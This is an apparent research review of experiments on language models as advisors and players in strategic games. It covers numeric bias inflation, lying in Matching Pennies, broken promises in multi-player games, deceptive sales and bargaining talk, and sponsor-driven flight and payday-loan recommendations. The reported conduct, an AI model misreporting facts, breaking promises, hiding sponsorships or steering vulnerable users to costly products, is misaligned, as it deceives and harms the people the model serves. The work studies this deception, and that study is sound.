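When language models play the Crawford–Sobel game, they report an exact number that is too high by roughly the size of their bias, and they don't become vaguer as the conflict grows. For the product worth 0.40 in the opening case, a typical model would report about 0.52. Nearly all the evidence comes from Hasani Balyani and colleagues, who made 39,569 calls to eight models at five levels of bias.

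### What they planned and what they added

Before collecting any messages, Hasani Balyani and colleagues registered a design and three hypotheses. They expected messages to reveal less as the bias grows, and to reveal less under a payoff-maximizing prompt than under an honesty prompt. They also expected models to reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. The planned run accounts for less than a third of the calls:

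| Part of the study | Models | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama-3.3-70B | 12,000 |
| Same design with reasoning models | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi-K3 | 11,999 |
| Same prompts with more reasoning effort | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,999 |
| Hint giving the equilibrium number of intervals | All eight | 6,400 |
| Hint giving an impossible number of intervals | All eight | 6,171 |

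They added the reasoning models because their central result had become a difference between reasoning models and the rest, which they couldn't show with the original four. That comparison is therefore exploratory. The finding that models add their bias to the state is also exploratory, since the plan included a straight-line fit only as a diagnostic.

Models still over-reveal when the analysis includes only the 12,000 calls of the planned run. The last column below comes from the preprint's first version, which covers only those calls. All figures are normalized mutual information.

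| Bias *b* | Most informative equilibrium | All models except Llama | Four planned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.529 | 0.960 | 0.944 |
| 0.04 | 0.327 | 0.907 | 0.894 |
| 0.08 | 0.221 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| 0.12 | 0.183 | 0.815 | 0.776 |

The models reveal 1.8 times as much as the equilibrium at the smallest positive bias and 4.5 times as much at the largest. These ratios depend on how the receiver reads the messages. In the first version, the planned models other than Llama score 0.81, 0.71, 0.60 and 0.58 at the four positive biases when the receiver uses only the stated number. These scores are lower but still well above the equilibrium.

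Excluding Llama for format violations is a little odd, because the first version reports violations in only 0.1% of the planned calls. Most of Llama's violations probably came from the later hint prompts, which are unrelated to the scores in the table. The planned-run column includes Llama and shows the same pattern, so the exclusion doesn't seem to matter much here.

### The state plus the bias

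To see what the models were writing, Hasani Balyani and colleagues fitted a straight line to the reported numbers. At zero bias, every model reported the state exactly. At *b* = 0.01, the smallest conflict in the study, 99.5% of reports equalled the state plus 0.01, to within 0.002. The models therefore went from always telling the literal truth to almost never telling it, but the information in their messages hardly changed.

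The first version gives the fit at each positive bias for the four planned models. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming an average state of 0.5.

| Bias *b* | Slope | Intercept | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.007 | about 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.994 | 0.035 | about 0.032 |
| 0.08 | 0.968 | 0.077 | about 0.061 |
| 0.12 | 0.904 | 0.130 | about 0.082 |

The inflation grows with the bias, so the models aren't just exaggerating by a fixed amount whenever a conflict exists. But in these four models, the inflation averages only about two thirds to four fifths of the bias. That is hard to reconcile with the 99.5% figure at *b* = 0.01, even though the later version keeps the planned data unchanged.

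Level-k reasoning with a single step fits best of the theories considered earlier. Lying costs would predict the same inflation only if *k* equaled 1, which would be a strange coincidence across several models from different companies. Still, the models may not be reasoning about the receiver. The payoff-maximizing prompt includes the sentence "You want the receiver to choose *a* close to *ω* + *b*" and gives both numbers. A model can add them and report the result without considering how the receiver will interpret it.

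Reports were also too high by about *b* under the neutral prompt, which states the payoffs but doesn't tell the models to pursue their own.

An appeal to honesty made little difference. In the first version, the gap in information between the payoff-maximizing and honesty prompts was 0.037 with the main receiver and −0.022 with the receiver that reads only numbers. The second hypothesis fails because the gap is tiny and its sign depends on the receiver.

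However, the information score ignores inflation, so a model could be completely honest under one prompt and inflate every report under the other without changing its score. The 99.5% figure is more useful. It pools all three prompts, which contributed equally, so even if every exception came from the honesty prompt, about 98% of the messages under that prompt still added the bias. That prompt included the sentence "Accurate and honest communication is important," but it also gave the model its payoff rule, which seems to have had more influence on the messages.

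### Why the information falls

As the first hypothesis predicted, information falls as the bias grows, and the drop isn't chance. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues resampled the 200 states, the slope was −1.20, with a 95% range from −1.32 to −0.95. They treat a negative slope as support for strategic vagueness, but they don't test what lowers the score. It can't be only that senders add the bias to the state, because a sender who always did exactly that would reveal everything at every bias, and the slope would be zero.

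One possibility is that messages bunch at the top of the scale. The prompt says that the receiver's action lies between 0 and 1, so a model may avoid writing a number above 1. If it reports "1" whenever the product's value plus *b* exceeds 1, then at *b* = 0.12 every product worth more than 0.88 gets the same message, and the receiver can't tell those products apart.

By itself this costs little information, because only the top eighth or so of the scale is affected. The statistical receiver makes it worse, because the cluster of reports at 1 tilts its fitted line and actions for other products move slightly too. Some of them then fall into the neighbouring one of the 20 bins, which the score treats as lost information. The next table gives approximate scores for a sender who adds exactly *b* and never reports more than 1:

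| Bias *b* | Measured | Bunching, receiver that fits a straight line | Bunching, receiver that treats "1" separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The measured score falls by about 0.15 between the smallest and largest positive bias. Bunching combined with a straight-line receiver would produce about the same fall, even without strategic vagueness. With a more flexible receiver, the score would fall by only about 0.04.

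But bunching can't be the whole explanation. At *b* = 0.12, the median sender loss was 0.0163, which is 0.0019 more than the 0.0144 loss under full revelation, and bunching accounts for only about 0.0004 of the difference. Models may also have inflated inconsistently. If a model reported the true state in one message out of six and added 0.12 in the rest, a receiver couldn't tell which messages were inflated, and the added loss would be about 0.0020. Inconsistency would also help explain why the four planned models inflated by only 0.08 on average at this bias.

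The decline also differs between models. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score falls by only about 0.01 over the positive biases, while GPT-4o's falls by about 0.24. If both models simply added *b* and stopped at 1, their scores would fall by the same amount. Hasani Balyani and colleagues have released the models' messages, so anyone could drop the products worth more than 0.88 and recalculate the scores. If most of the decline disappeared, bunching would be the main cause.

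### Telling the models how many intervals to use

The models might have avoided the partition equilibrium because they couldn't work it out. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has at each bias, but not where the cut-offs lie. They counted the messages that gave the correct interval for the state.

At *b* = 0.04, the hint is four intervals, and the equilibrium cut-offs are 0.010, 0.180 and 0.510. A model that divided the scale equally would put the cut-offs at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and fail the test.

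A second version of the prompt gave a number of intervals two higher than the maximum, for which no equilibrium exists. At *b* = 0.12, for example, the formula for four intervals gives the lowest one a length of −0.47. Hasani Balyani and colleagues counted how often a model disregarded the number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium. Each cell gives the percentages at *b* = 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12.

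| Model | Told the correct number | Told an impossible number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98, 99, 96, 84 | 9, 14, 35, 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80, 80, 65, 75 | 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27, 28, 41, 64 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 41, 45, 20, 21 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| The four other models | never more than 0.5 | 0 at every bias |

With the correct hint, the two groups of models don't overlap. Among the models without reasoning training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started to use intervals at *b* = 0.04, but it used more of them than the hint gave and chose its own cut-offs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ignored the hint.

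When given the impossible hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned to the true partition in up to 35% of messages. It could hardly have done so without working out how many intervals are possible, so this is the best evidence that any of these models can find the equilibrium without being told that number.

GPT-5.5 almost never did this. When the hint gave the correct number, it stated the right interval in 65% to 80% of messages, but that number was already part of the solution. Its near-zero rate under the impossible hint could mean either that it can't find the number itself or that it noticed the error and followed the instruction anyway, as instruction tuning would encourage. Reasoning models took two to three times as long over the impossible hint as over a feasible one, so they may well have noticed that something was wrong.

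GPT-5.5's figure for *b* = 0.12 is also based on 89 messages instead of 200. Nearly all the missing messages are for consecutive states in the random list, so their absence probably doesn't distort the result much.

### Able but not inclined?

Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can act strategically but do so only when asked.

Stating the correct cut-offs may show only that a model can recall a formula and apply it. Crawford and Sobel's example with squared losses and equally likely states dates from 1982, and its solution probably appears many times in the model's training data. A better test would change the game so that the formula no longer works, for instance by making valuable products more common than poor ones. The receiver would then no longer act on the midpoint of an interval, and the intervals would no longer grow by 4*b*.

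The word "failure" is harder to defend, because even a sender that understood the game perfectly would have had good reason not to use the equilibrium partition without a hint. Against a receiver that adapts to the sender, at *b* = 0.01, the sender loses 0.0001 under full revelation and 0.0034 under the partition, over thirty times as much. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' own comparison of losses with and without the hint, the hint moved the reasoning models close to the equilibrium at that bias and increased their losses.

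So the experiment can't distinguish a model that prefers to be informative from one that has calculated that vagueness wouldn't raise its payoff, or from one that ignores the receiver. A receiver with fixed responses would help separate these explanations. Suppose the prompt said that at *b* = 0.12 the receiver acts on 0.13 after any message indicating a value below 0.26, and on 0.63 after any other message. For an advisor with a product worth 0.20, the best action is 0.32. If it writes "0.32" by default, the receiver acts on 0.63 and the advisor loses 0.096. If it writes "below 0.26", it loses only 0.036. A model that understood the incentive and followed it would change its message.

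The comprehension test is of limited help. In the first version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 15 questions correctly, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 and Llama only 1. That version counts GPT-4o as passing, although 13 out of 15 is below the 90% failure threshold. Llama was evidently responding to the bias, although the first version suggests it may have just been repeating the state it was given. A model that repeats the state has an intercept of zero, and over the positive biases all four models had intercepts between 0.05 and 0.08. Llama usually answered the test questions with an endpoint of the scale, so the test may have measured its understanding of the questions more than its understanding of the game.

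### How far one study goes

Nobody seems to have repeated this graded test with other models, so the evidence that inflation varies with the bias comes from a single preprint. The planned run cost about $5 in model fees, so repeating it would be cheap.

The design also makes numerical answers likely, because the prompt gives the state to six decimal places, asks for one short message, and includes no other information about the product. Most people asking for advice don't want a number between 0 and 1, and a real advisor usually has many facts to choose from. A model advising a real person could be vague by leaving some of those facts out, which this game doesn't allow. The study also covers only upward biases of up to 0.12, and its statistical receiver can't show whether a person would have believed the inflated numbers.

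The closest independent evidence comes from *Read, Then Shade?* (2026), in which vision-language models look at a picture of a red circle and report its position to a client. The model's payoff is highest if the client ends up 3 units to one side of the circle. Adding a sentence that the client wants the circle's true position didn't stop the misreporting. With images, two Qwen models still shifted 116 and 120 of their 120 reports. This supports the finding that models report the value their payoff favors even when the prompt makes the conflict explicit, and extends it to shifts both left and right. But the payoff target is always 3 units from the circle, so the experiment can't show whether misreporting grows with the size of the conflict.

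In *Read, Then Shade?*, InternVL3 rarely shifted its reports when it had to read the position from an image, but this may not indicate honesty. A model can state the position correctly and still fail to apply the payoff to it if it has to report before working through the steps. Its report may then be accurate only because it hasn't connected the position with what it would gain by misreporting it, and it might start to inflate its reports when given room to reason.

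Other recent papers are closely related but do not address the same question. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) uses the same squared losses, but its sender is a learning algorithm, not a language model. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) uses language models to simulate people in a supply-chain game, where a manufacturer with a private demand forecast sends a message to a supplier, who then chooses how much capacity to build. The paper tests whether messages rise with the forecast, but not how they change with the size of the conflict. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), "cheap talk" means messages that models exchange before each round of a repeated game, with no hidden fact to report.

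## Model senders who can lie outright

Language models sometimes lie when a message can only be true or false, and how often depends heavily on the game. Several models lie whenever there is anything to gain, but we lack evidence that lying becomes steadily more common as the gain grows. Earlier studies of the number game couldn't settle this because a model in that game can exaggerate by a tiny amount, while a model that has chosen A and writes "I chose B" has no smaller lie available.

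### Games with two options

Taylor and Bergen's main game is Matching Pennies. The model and another player each choose A or B. The model earns 20 points if the choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. The model chooses first, in secret, and then writes a message before the other player chooses.

A trusting opponent who reads "I chose A" picks B, so the model earns 20 points if it lied and nothing if it told the truth. If the message reveals nothing, the opponent has to guess, and the model earns 10 points on average. The model's instructions are to earn as many points as possible, with no mention of deception.

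Taylor and Bergen ran this game 144 times with each of 18 models and compared it with four variations. Every model misreported its choice in at least some conditions, and the highest rate in the standard game was about 50%. The table shows how many models misreported significantly less in each variation. It also gives counts for two models, calculated from Taylor and Bergen's test statistics.

| Condition | Models misreporting less than in the standard game | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-OSS-120B |
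|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | – | 23 of 144 | 32 of 144 |
| All payoffs are zero | 11 of 18 | 1 of 143 | 1 of 144 |
| The other player has already chosen | 11 of 18 | 0 of 144 | 0 of 144 |
| Reminder that lying is morally wrong | 8 of 18 | 0 of 144 | 1 of 144 |
| Cooperative game | 4 of 18 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

These two models almost stopped misreporting when it couldn't benefit them, so a general habit of writing false messages doesn't explain their behaviour. The reminder worked well for both, but Llama 3 70B still misreported fairly often after receiving it.

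The cooperative game is a poor control because models may have a reason to mislead in it. Both players can do well by choosing A together, but B is safer. Across all models, 244 messages said A when the model had chosen B, and only 66 said B when it had chosen A. Taylor and Bergen suggest that models were protecting themselves by taking the safe option while encouraging the other player to choose A. They also consider a more mundane explanation, that models have trouble comparing the payoffs. The version with zero payoffs gives models no such reason to mislead.

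Even in the competitive game, most models lied less than a points-maximizer facing a trusting opponent would. If GPT-4 Turbo's other 121 messages were truthful, it would have earned about 3 points per game against a trusting opponent, compared with the 10 it could expect from sending uninformative messages.

Models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to adjust their lying more to the situation. Taylor and Bergen count four of the six correlations, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59, as significant, although the printed *p*-value for one of the four is 0.12 and may be a misprint. The reasoning versions of Mistral Small and Qwen3-30B also misreported much more than the ordinary versions. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning versions have usually had other additional training too.

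The results may also depend on how explicitly the prompt states what the other player knows. When Taylor and Bergen made this more explicit, Llama 3 70B misreported significantly less in the competitive game.

### Promises that the experimenter assigns

If an advisor says that a product worth 0.40 is worth 0.52, the statement is false when the advisor makes it. But a promise to contribute five tokens is broken only if the speaker later contributes fewer, perhaps after an honest change of mind.

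In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine models would keep public promises in six games with three to five players. The models didn't make the promises themselves. The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, instructed it to maximize its own payout, and asked for its actual choice.

On average, the models broke 56.6% of these promises. The rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with the number of players.

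These percentages depend on which promises the experimenters assigned. In the Public Goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the players. A player that cares only about its own payout contributes nothing. Since the assigned promises are spread evenly from 0 to 5 tokens, this player breaks five promises out of six, or 83%, even if it never reads them.

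GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B each broke 83% of their promises in this game, while Qwen3-30B kept all of its promises. The first three models' strategy would have looked perfectly honest if the experimenters had assigned only promises to contribute nothing.

A model judge scored the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. This is consistent with the models choosing the action with the best payout and ignoring what they had announced. However, a model may notice a conflict without writing about it, particularly when the prompt asks only for "brief reasoning".

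Shi and colleagues also found that models took 72.9% of opportunities to gain by breaking a promise when this didn't harm the group, but only 38.4% when it did. The two kinds of opportunity mostly come from different games, so the gap may not reflect concern for others. GPT-5 took every harmful opportunity in Public Goods, so the average doesn't show that it avoided harming the group.

### Planned lies and repeated play

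A later study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let models make their own promises. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model privately wrote down its intended action and planned announcement, made a public announcement, and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others.

When all five players were copies of the same model, the rate of broken promises varied so much between games that a single figure for how often a model lies would be nearly meaningless. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill equally and each can order a cheap or an expensive dish. It broke 15.3% in Weakest Link, where the group's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 0% in Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's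 Dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice.

High rates of promise-breaking don't always indicate selfishness, either. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma, about as many as GPT-5.2, but it announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Its average payoff was 2.99, close to the 3.00 that everyone gets when all order the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 players ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. Any one copy of Llama could have earned more by ordering the expensive dish it had announced.

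Most of the broken promises were already planned in private. In the Diner's Dilemma and El Farol Bar, where going to a bar pays off only if fewer than half the players go, GPT-5.2 and Llama had planned at least 96% of theirs. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% and usually changed its plan after hearing the announcements. The planning stage may encourage lies, because asking separately for an intended action and an announcement suggests that the two could differ.

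Repeated play affected the models in different ways:

| Model and game | Promises broken at the start | Promises broken later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90–100% | 90–100% throughout |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12–28% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97–100% | 1% by the ninth round |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Public Goods | 97–100% | 8% by the tenth round |
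| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33–38% from the fifth round, then still elevated |

A falling rate could mean only that a model had started to announce its selfish choices. But Claude's trust in the other players in Public Goods rose from 1.00 to 4.19 on a five-point scale, so its copies had probably started cooperating as well.

Merrill and Srivastava's investment game is also repeated. The advisor earns commissions that are hidden from the investor, and the investor can pay for an audit. Merrill and Srivastava sampled several replies to each situation and kept one honest and one deceptive reply, so half the dataset is deceptive by design. The dataset therefore can't show how often the advisor lies, or whether higher commissions make lies more common or audits make them rarer.

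In the dataset, the same model can give honest or deceptive advice in exactly the same situation. To find out when it settles on one, Merrill and Srivastava cut its written reasoning after a given sentence and generated 50 continuations. If 10 of the 50 end in deception when the cut comes just before a sentence, and 40 do when it comes just after, that sentence has raised the probability of deception from 20% to 80%.

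They did this for four reasoning models in five settings, including a used-car sale, a job negotiation and the investment game. Between 16% and 58% of deceptive replies, depending on the model, contained a sentence that raised the probability by more than 30 percentage points. On average, the first such sentence came 57% to 67% of the way through the reasoning, before the model had given any advice.

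The results also hint at which way each model initially leaned. For GPT-OSS-20B, only 16% of deceptive replies contained a sharp turn towards deception, while 71% of honest replies contained a sharp turn towards honesty. That would make sense if the model usually started out likely to deceive. If the probability of deception starts at 90%, it has to fall 90 points over an honest reply but can rise only 10 over a deceptive one. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B showed the opposite pattern, with sharp turns in 58% of deceptive replies and 21% of honest ones. This evidence is indirect and covers only situations in which the model produced both kinds of reply.

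### Sales talk, advice and bargaining

Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in longer conversations. The four scenarios are a seller trying to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity worker asking for a donation, and two players bargaining over books, hats and balls.

The table gives each model's belief misalignment (how far the conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth) when nobody has asked it to deceive. These are the converted scores from 0 to 1, not percentages of lies.

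| Model | House | Nutrition | Charity | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
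| Mistral-Instruct | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

No model is consistently the most misleading. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has the highest score as a house seller but one of the lower scores as a nutritionist.

Abdulhai and colleagues say that models deceive in about 26% of their messages by default. That figure equals the average share of messages that a model judge labelled deceptive across the four tasks: 36% for the house, 12% for nutrition, 17% for the charity and 40% for bargaining. Bargaining has the highest share of messages labelled deceptive but the lowest average misalignment. The charity task has the highest average misalignment, even though its default prompt includes an instruction to inform the user "as accurately as possible".

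Abdulhai and colleagues found that most models became more misleading in the bargaining task when told to lie. They report increases of more than 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But GPT-4o mini already scored 0.48 by default, so an increase of 0.6 would take it above the maximum of 1. The reported increase and the default score can't be on the same scale, and only the direction of the change is reliable.

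Other instructions had less predictable effects. Telling models to maximize their utility "at all costs" reduced misalignment in the bargaining task. Telling them to be honest in the house task reduced Gemma's score from 0.48 to 0.33 but raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.67 to 0.75.

It is also unclear how freely the sellers chose to lie. Abdulhai and colleagues say they generated scenarios covering every combination of features that the seller could describe truthfully, lie about or omit, and sampled evenly from these. If they assigned some of the lies this way, the default scores overstate how often models would lie on their own.

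### Does lying increase with the gain?

None of these five studies set out to vary the size of the gain while keeping everything else fixed:

| Study | What changes | What this shows about larger gains |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Bergen | Whether points are at stake and whether a lie can affect the result | Many models lie more when it can pay, but the size of the gain is not tested |
| Shi and colleagues, assigned promises | The game, the promise and the number of players | The gain varies, but the published rates don't separate small gains from large ones |
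| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | The game, the round and the mix of models | Payoffs stay fixed within each game |
| Merrill and Srivastava | The situation | A dataset that is half deceptive by design can't show a change in the rate |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | The task and the instructions | Stronger instructions are not larger gains |

The Public Goods results allow a partial test. A token in the pool returns 1.5/*n* to the player who contributed it, where *n* is the number of players, so withholding that token gains the player

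1 − 1.5/*n*

A player gains 0.5 for each token it withholds in a three-player game and 0.7 in a five-player game. The gain from breaking a promise therefore ranges from as little as 0.5 for a promise of one token up to 3.5 for a promise of five.

Across this sevenfold range of gains, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B broke essentially every promise they could gain by breaking, while Qwen3-30B broke none. For the first three models, the pattern looks like a step, because they already broke nearly all of these promises at the smallest gain and larger gains could hardly increase the rate.

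Whether other models break a promise could still depend on how many tokens they promised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 42% and 49% of its promises in this game, and Llama-3.3-70B between 35% and 41%. Either model might have kept small promises and broken large ones, or the reverse. Shi and colleagues could check this by sorting their existing results according to the number of tokens promised.

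In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' number game, the frequency of false reports also jumped, from never at zero bias to almost always at a bias of 0.01. Beyond that, the bias mainly affected how far the reports were from the truth. A larger conflict of interest can therefore make lies bigger without making them more frequent.

A yes-or-no version of the opening case would test more directly how often the advisor lies. The advisor could say only whether a product is worth more or less than 0.5, and a trusting buyer would act as if it were worth 0.75 or 0.25. The advisor gains by lying only if the product is worth between 0.5 − *b* and 0.5, so an advisor that lies whenever it gains would lie for 4% of products at *b* = 0.04 and 12% at *b* = 0.12.

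The overall rate of lying would rise smoothly with the bias *b*, although for any one product the advisor switches from truth to lie at a single value of *b*. For the product worth 0.40, that value is 0.10. A model that exaggerates whenever the prompt mentions a conflict would instead output "above 0.5" for every product, and so lie about half of them at any positive bias.

### Why numbers can look more honest than dialogue

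The models in the number game seem transparent because a calibrated receiver can correct for their predictable inflation. Occasional lies about a choice between two options are much harder to correct for. If GPT-4 Turbo chose A and B equally often, misreported each 16% of the time and told the truth otherwise, its messages would have a normalized mutual information of about 0.37, compared with 0.96 for the number reports at *b* = 0.01.

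Sellers often can't answer a buyer's question with a slight exaggeration, for example when the buyer asks whether a house has a garage. If a seller says "yes" about every house, an experienced buyer learns nothing from the answer, because it is the same whether or not there is a garage.

The experiments differ in other ways that make dialogue look worse. The number prompt gives the model a target it can simply write down, while the house prompt asks it to persuade somebody, and its training data probably contains a lot of sales talk. The listener in the house task is also fairly credulous, whereas the number game uses a statistical receiver that has learned to correct the reports.

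The contrast therefore doesn't show that models are more honest when they write numbers. To test that, an experimenter would need to keep the facts, payoffs and receiver the same and change only the form of the message, as Minozzi and Woon did with people.

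## Model advisors paid by commission or sponsorship

When a company asks language models to favour sponsored products, many recommend them even when they cost about twice as much as an equivalent. The models mislead customers through which product they recommend, how warmly they describe it and what they leave out, but they almost never state a false fact about either product. The size of the commission seems to make little difference.

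Most of the evidence on model advisors paid by commission or sponsorship comes from one flight-booking test and a partial replication. The assistant in that test chooses between two products, so it can serve the company just by recommending the one that is worse for the user.

### The flight-booking test

Wu and colleagues tested 23 models from seven families on the flight-booking task described earlier, in which the sponsored flight costs about twice as much as the alternative. They ran 100 trials per model for every combination of customer type and reasoning setting.

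Wu and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of conflict, drawing on American advertising law and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers tell the truth, give enough information, stay relevant and speak clearly. The table gives percentages for four of the models. In cells with two figures, the first is for poorer customers and the second for richer ones, both with reasoning switched on. Rows three to five count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

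| What the model does | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the dearer, sponsored flight | 83 | 50 | 37 | 28 |
| Brings up the sponsored flight when the customer has chosen another | 100, 100 | 94, 93 | 66, 93 | 56, 69 |
| Describes the sponsored flight more favourably | 93, 97 | 18, 43 | 3, 34 | 0, 0 |
| Doesn't disclose the sponsorship | 38, 35 | 84, 81 | 74, 65 | 100, 100 |
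| Leaves out the price | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Advertises a study service after solving a maths problem | 47 | 0 | 39 | 25 |
| Suggests a predatory lender to someone short of money | 60 or more | 60 or more | 60 or more | 0–1 |

(For Claude's second row, the text of the study gives 28% and 50%, which doesn't match its own table.)

### Which flight the model recommends

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged only 28%. It never recommended the sponsored flight with extended reasoning, so its rate without reasoning must have been about 55%.

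Wu and colleagues had no condition without a sponsor, so we can't tell from their figures alone whether the sponsorship instruction caused their results. *Just Ask for a Table*, a replication with ten open-weight models plus GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, provides stronger evidence. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, but in only 3.7% when the customer asked the assistant to disregard any instruction to favour sponsors. That request also tells the models that the customer dislikes sponsorship, so it isn't a perfect control. But given the size of the drop, the models would probably have chosen the cheaper flight most of the time if nobody had mentioned sponsors.

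The replication supports only a weaker version of the main result. Three of its 12 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and rates ranged from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B.

The rates also depend on which model labels the replies. GPT-4o counted 47% of the open-weight models' replies as sponsored recommendations, gpt-oss-120b counted 65% of the same replies, and GPT-4o mini counted 71%. In an early version, the replicators set the judge's limit too low, at 64 tokens (fragments of text). The judge used them all on reasoning and never reached a verdict, so the measured sponsored rate was only 4.7%.

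### Richer and poorer customers

Models recommended the sponsored flight to richer customers 64.1% of the time and to poorer ones 48.6% of the time. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. (Wu and colleagues give three different rates for Gemini 3 Pro with poorer customers: 0%, 8% and 27%. Only 8% fits the model's reported average and gap.)

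The customer profiles differ in more than wealth. The richer customers, who include a neurosurgeon and a senior attorney, are flying to a concert, a holiday or a professional retreat. Most of the poorer customers, who include warehouse and fast-food workers, have an urgent problem with their family, home or job. A model may therefore be reacting to the reason for the trip as well as to the customer's income. All ten open-weight models in the replication showed a gap in the same direction, but the replicators used the same profiles.

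In another test, Wu and colleagues told models how much money the customer had. When the customer could afford only the cheaper flight, models still recommended the more expensive one in 21.4% of trials on average. This rose to 31.5% when the customer could afford neither. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning recommended the more expensive flight to 93.3% of the poorer customers who couldn't afford either.

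Reasoning didn't reliably protect customers. It raised the rate of sponsored recommendations to richer customers by 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10.4. It lowered the rate for poorer customers by 9.0 points, but the margin of error was 10.5, so the drop could be due to chance. One explanation for the difference is that reasoning makes a model more likely to consider whether the customer can afford the more expensive flight. Larger models treated customers better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families but worse in four others, which suggests that differences in training matter more than size.

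### Interruptions, praise and omissions

In the second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and every model sometimes brought up the sponsored flight anyway. This slows the customer down, but it doesn't have to mislead them. The harm depends on how the model describes the sponsored flight, and a customer who learns that it costs twice as much can easily ignore it.

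Language models acting as judges found no false statements about price, flight time or stopovers in any reply. But some models praised the sponsored flight nearly every time they mentioned it. Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, and argue that a neutral assistant would therefore describe the sponsored flight more favourably in at most half of its replies. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in about 95% of its replies.

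Models hid prices in 21% of replies on average, but older models account for much of this. GPT-3.5 left out the price in 92% of replies and Claude 3 Haiku in 87%, while the four models in the table almost never did. Models failed to disclose the sponsorship much more often, 65% of the time on average.

The models that praised the sponsored flight least were not the ones that disclosed the sponsorship most often. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never favoured the sponsored flight in its wording, but it also almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast praised the flight nearly every time but disclosed the sponsorship in more than 60% of replies. Claude's failure to disclose probably does less harm, because its replies included the price and rarely promoted the flight.

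The disclosure figures are the least certain. In the replication, GPT-4o classified 33% of all replies as concealing a sponsorship, while gpt-oss-120b classified 5% of the same replies that way. In an early version, the replicators accidentally let the judge read the models' private reasoning. The judge counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure, so the measured concealment rate was 3%.

### Study services and payday loans

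The last two conflicts use a different system prompt, which asks the assistant to promote sponsors only when "necessary for the user's benefit". In the first, a student asks for help with a maths problem and the sponsors are study services such as Chegg. Every model solved the problem itself, so the service was unnecessary, but many advertised it anyway. Reasoning often made this more common. Gemini 2.5 Flash advertised the service in 13% of replies without reasoning and 74% with it.

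In the second test, the sponsors are payday lenders, which offer very expensive short-term loans. The customer may need money for rent or for a younger brother's insulin, or may have just gambled away their life savings. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested a sponsored lender in at most 1% of replies. The nine other models did so at least 60% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini did so every time when run without reasoning.

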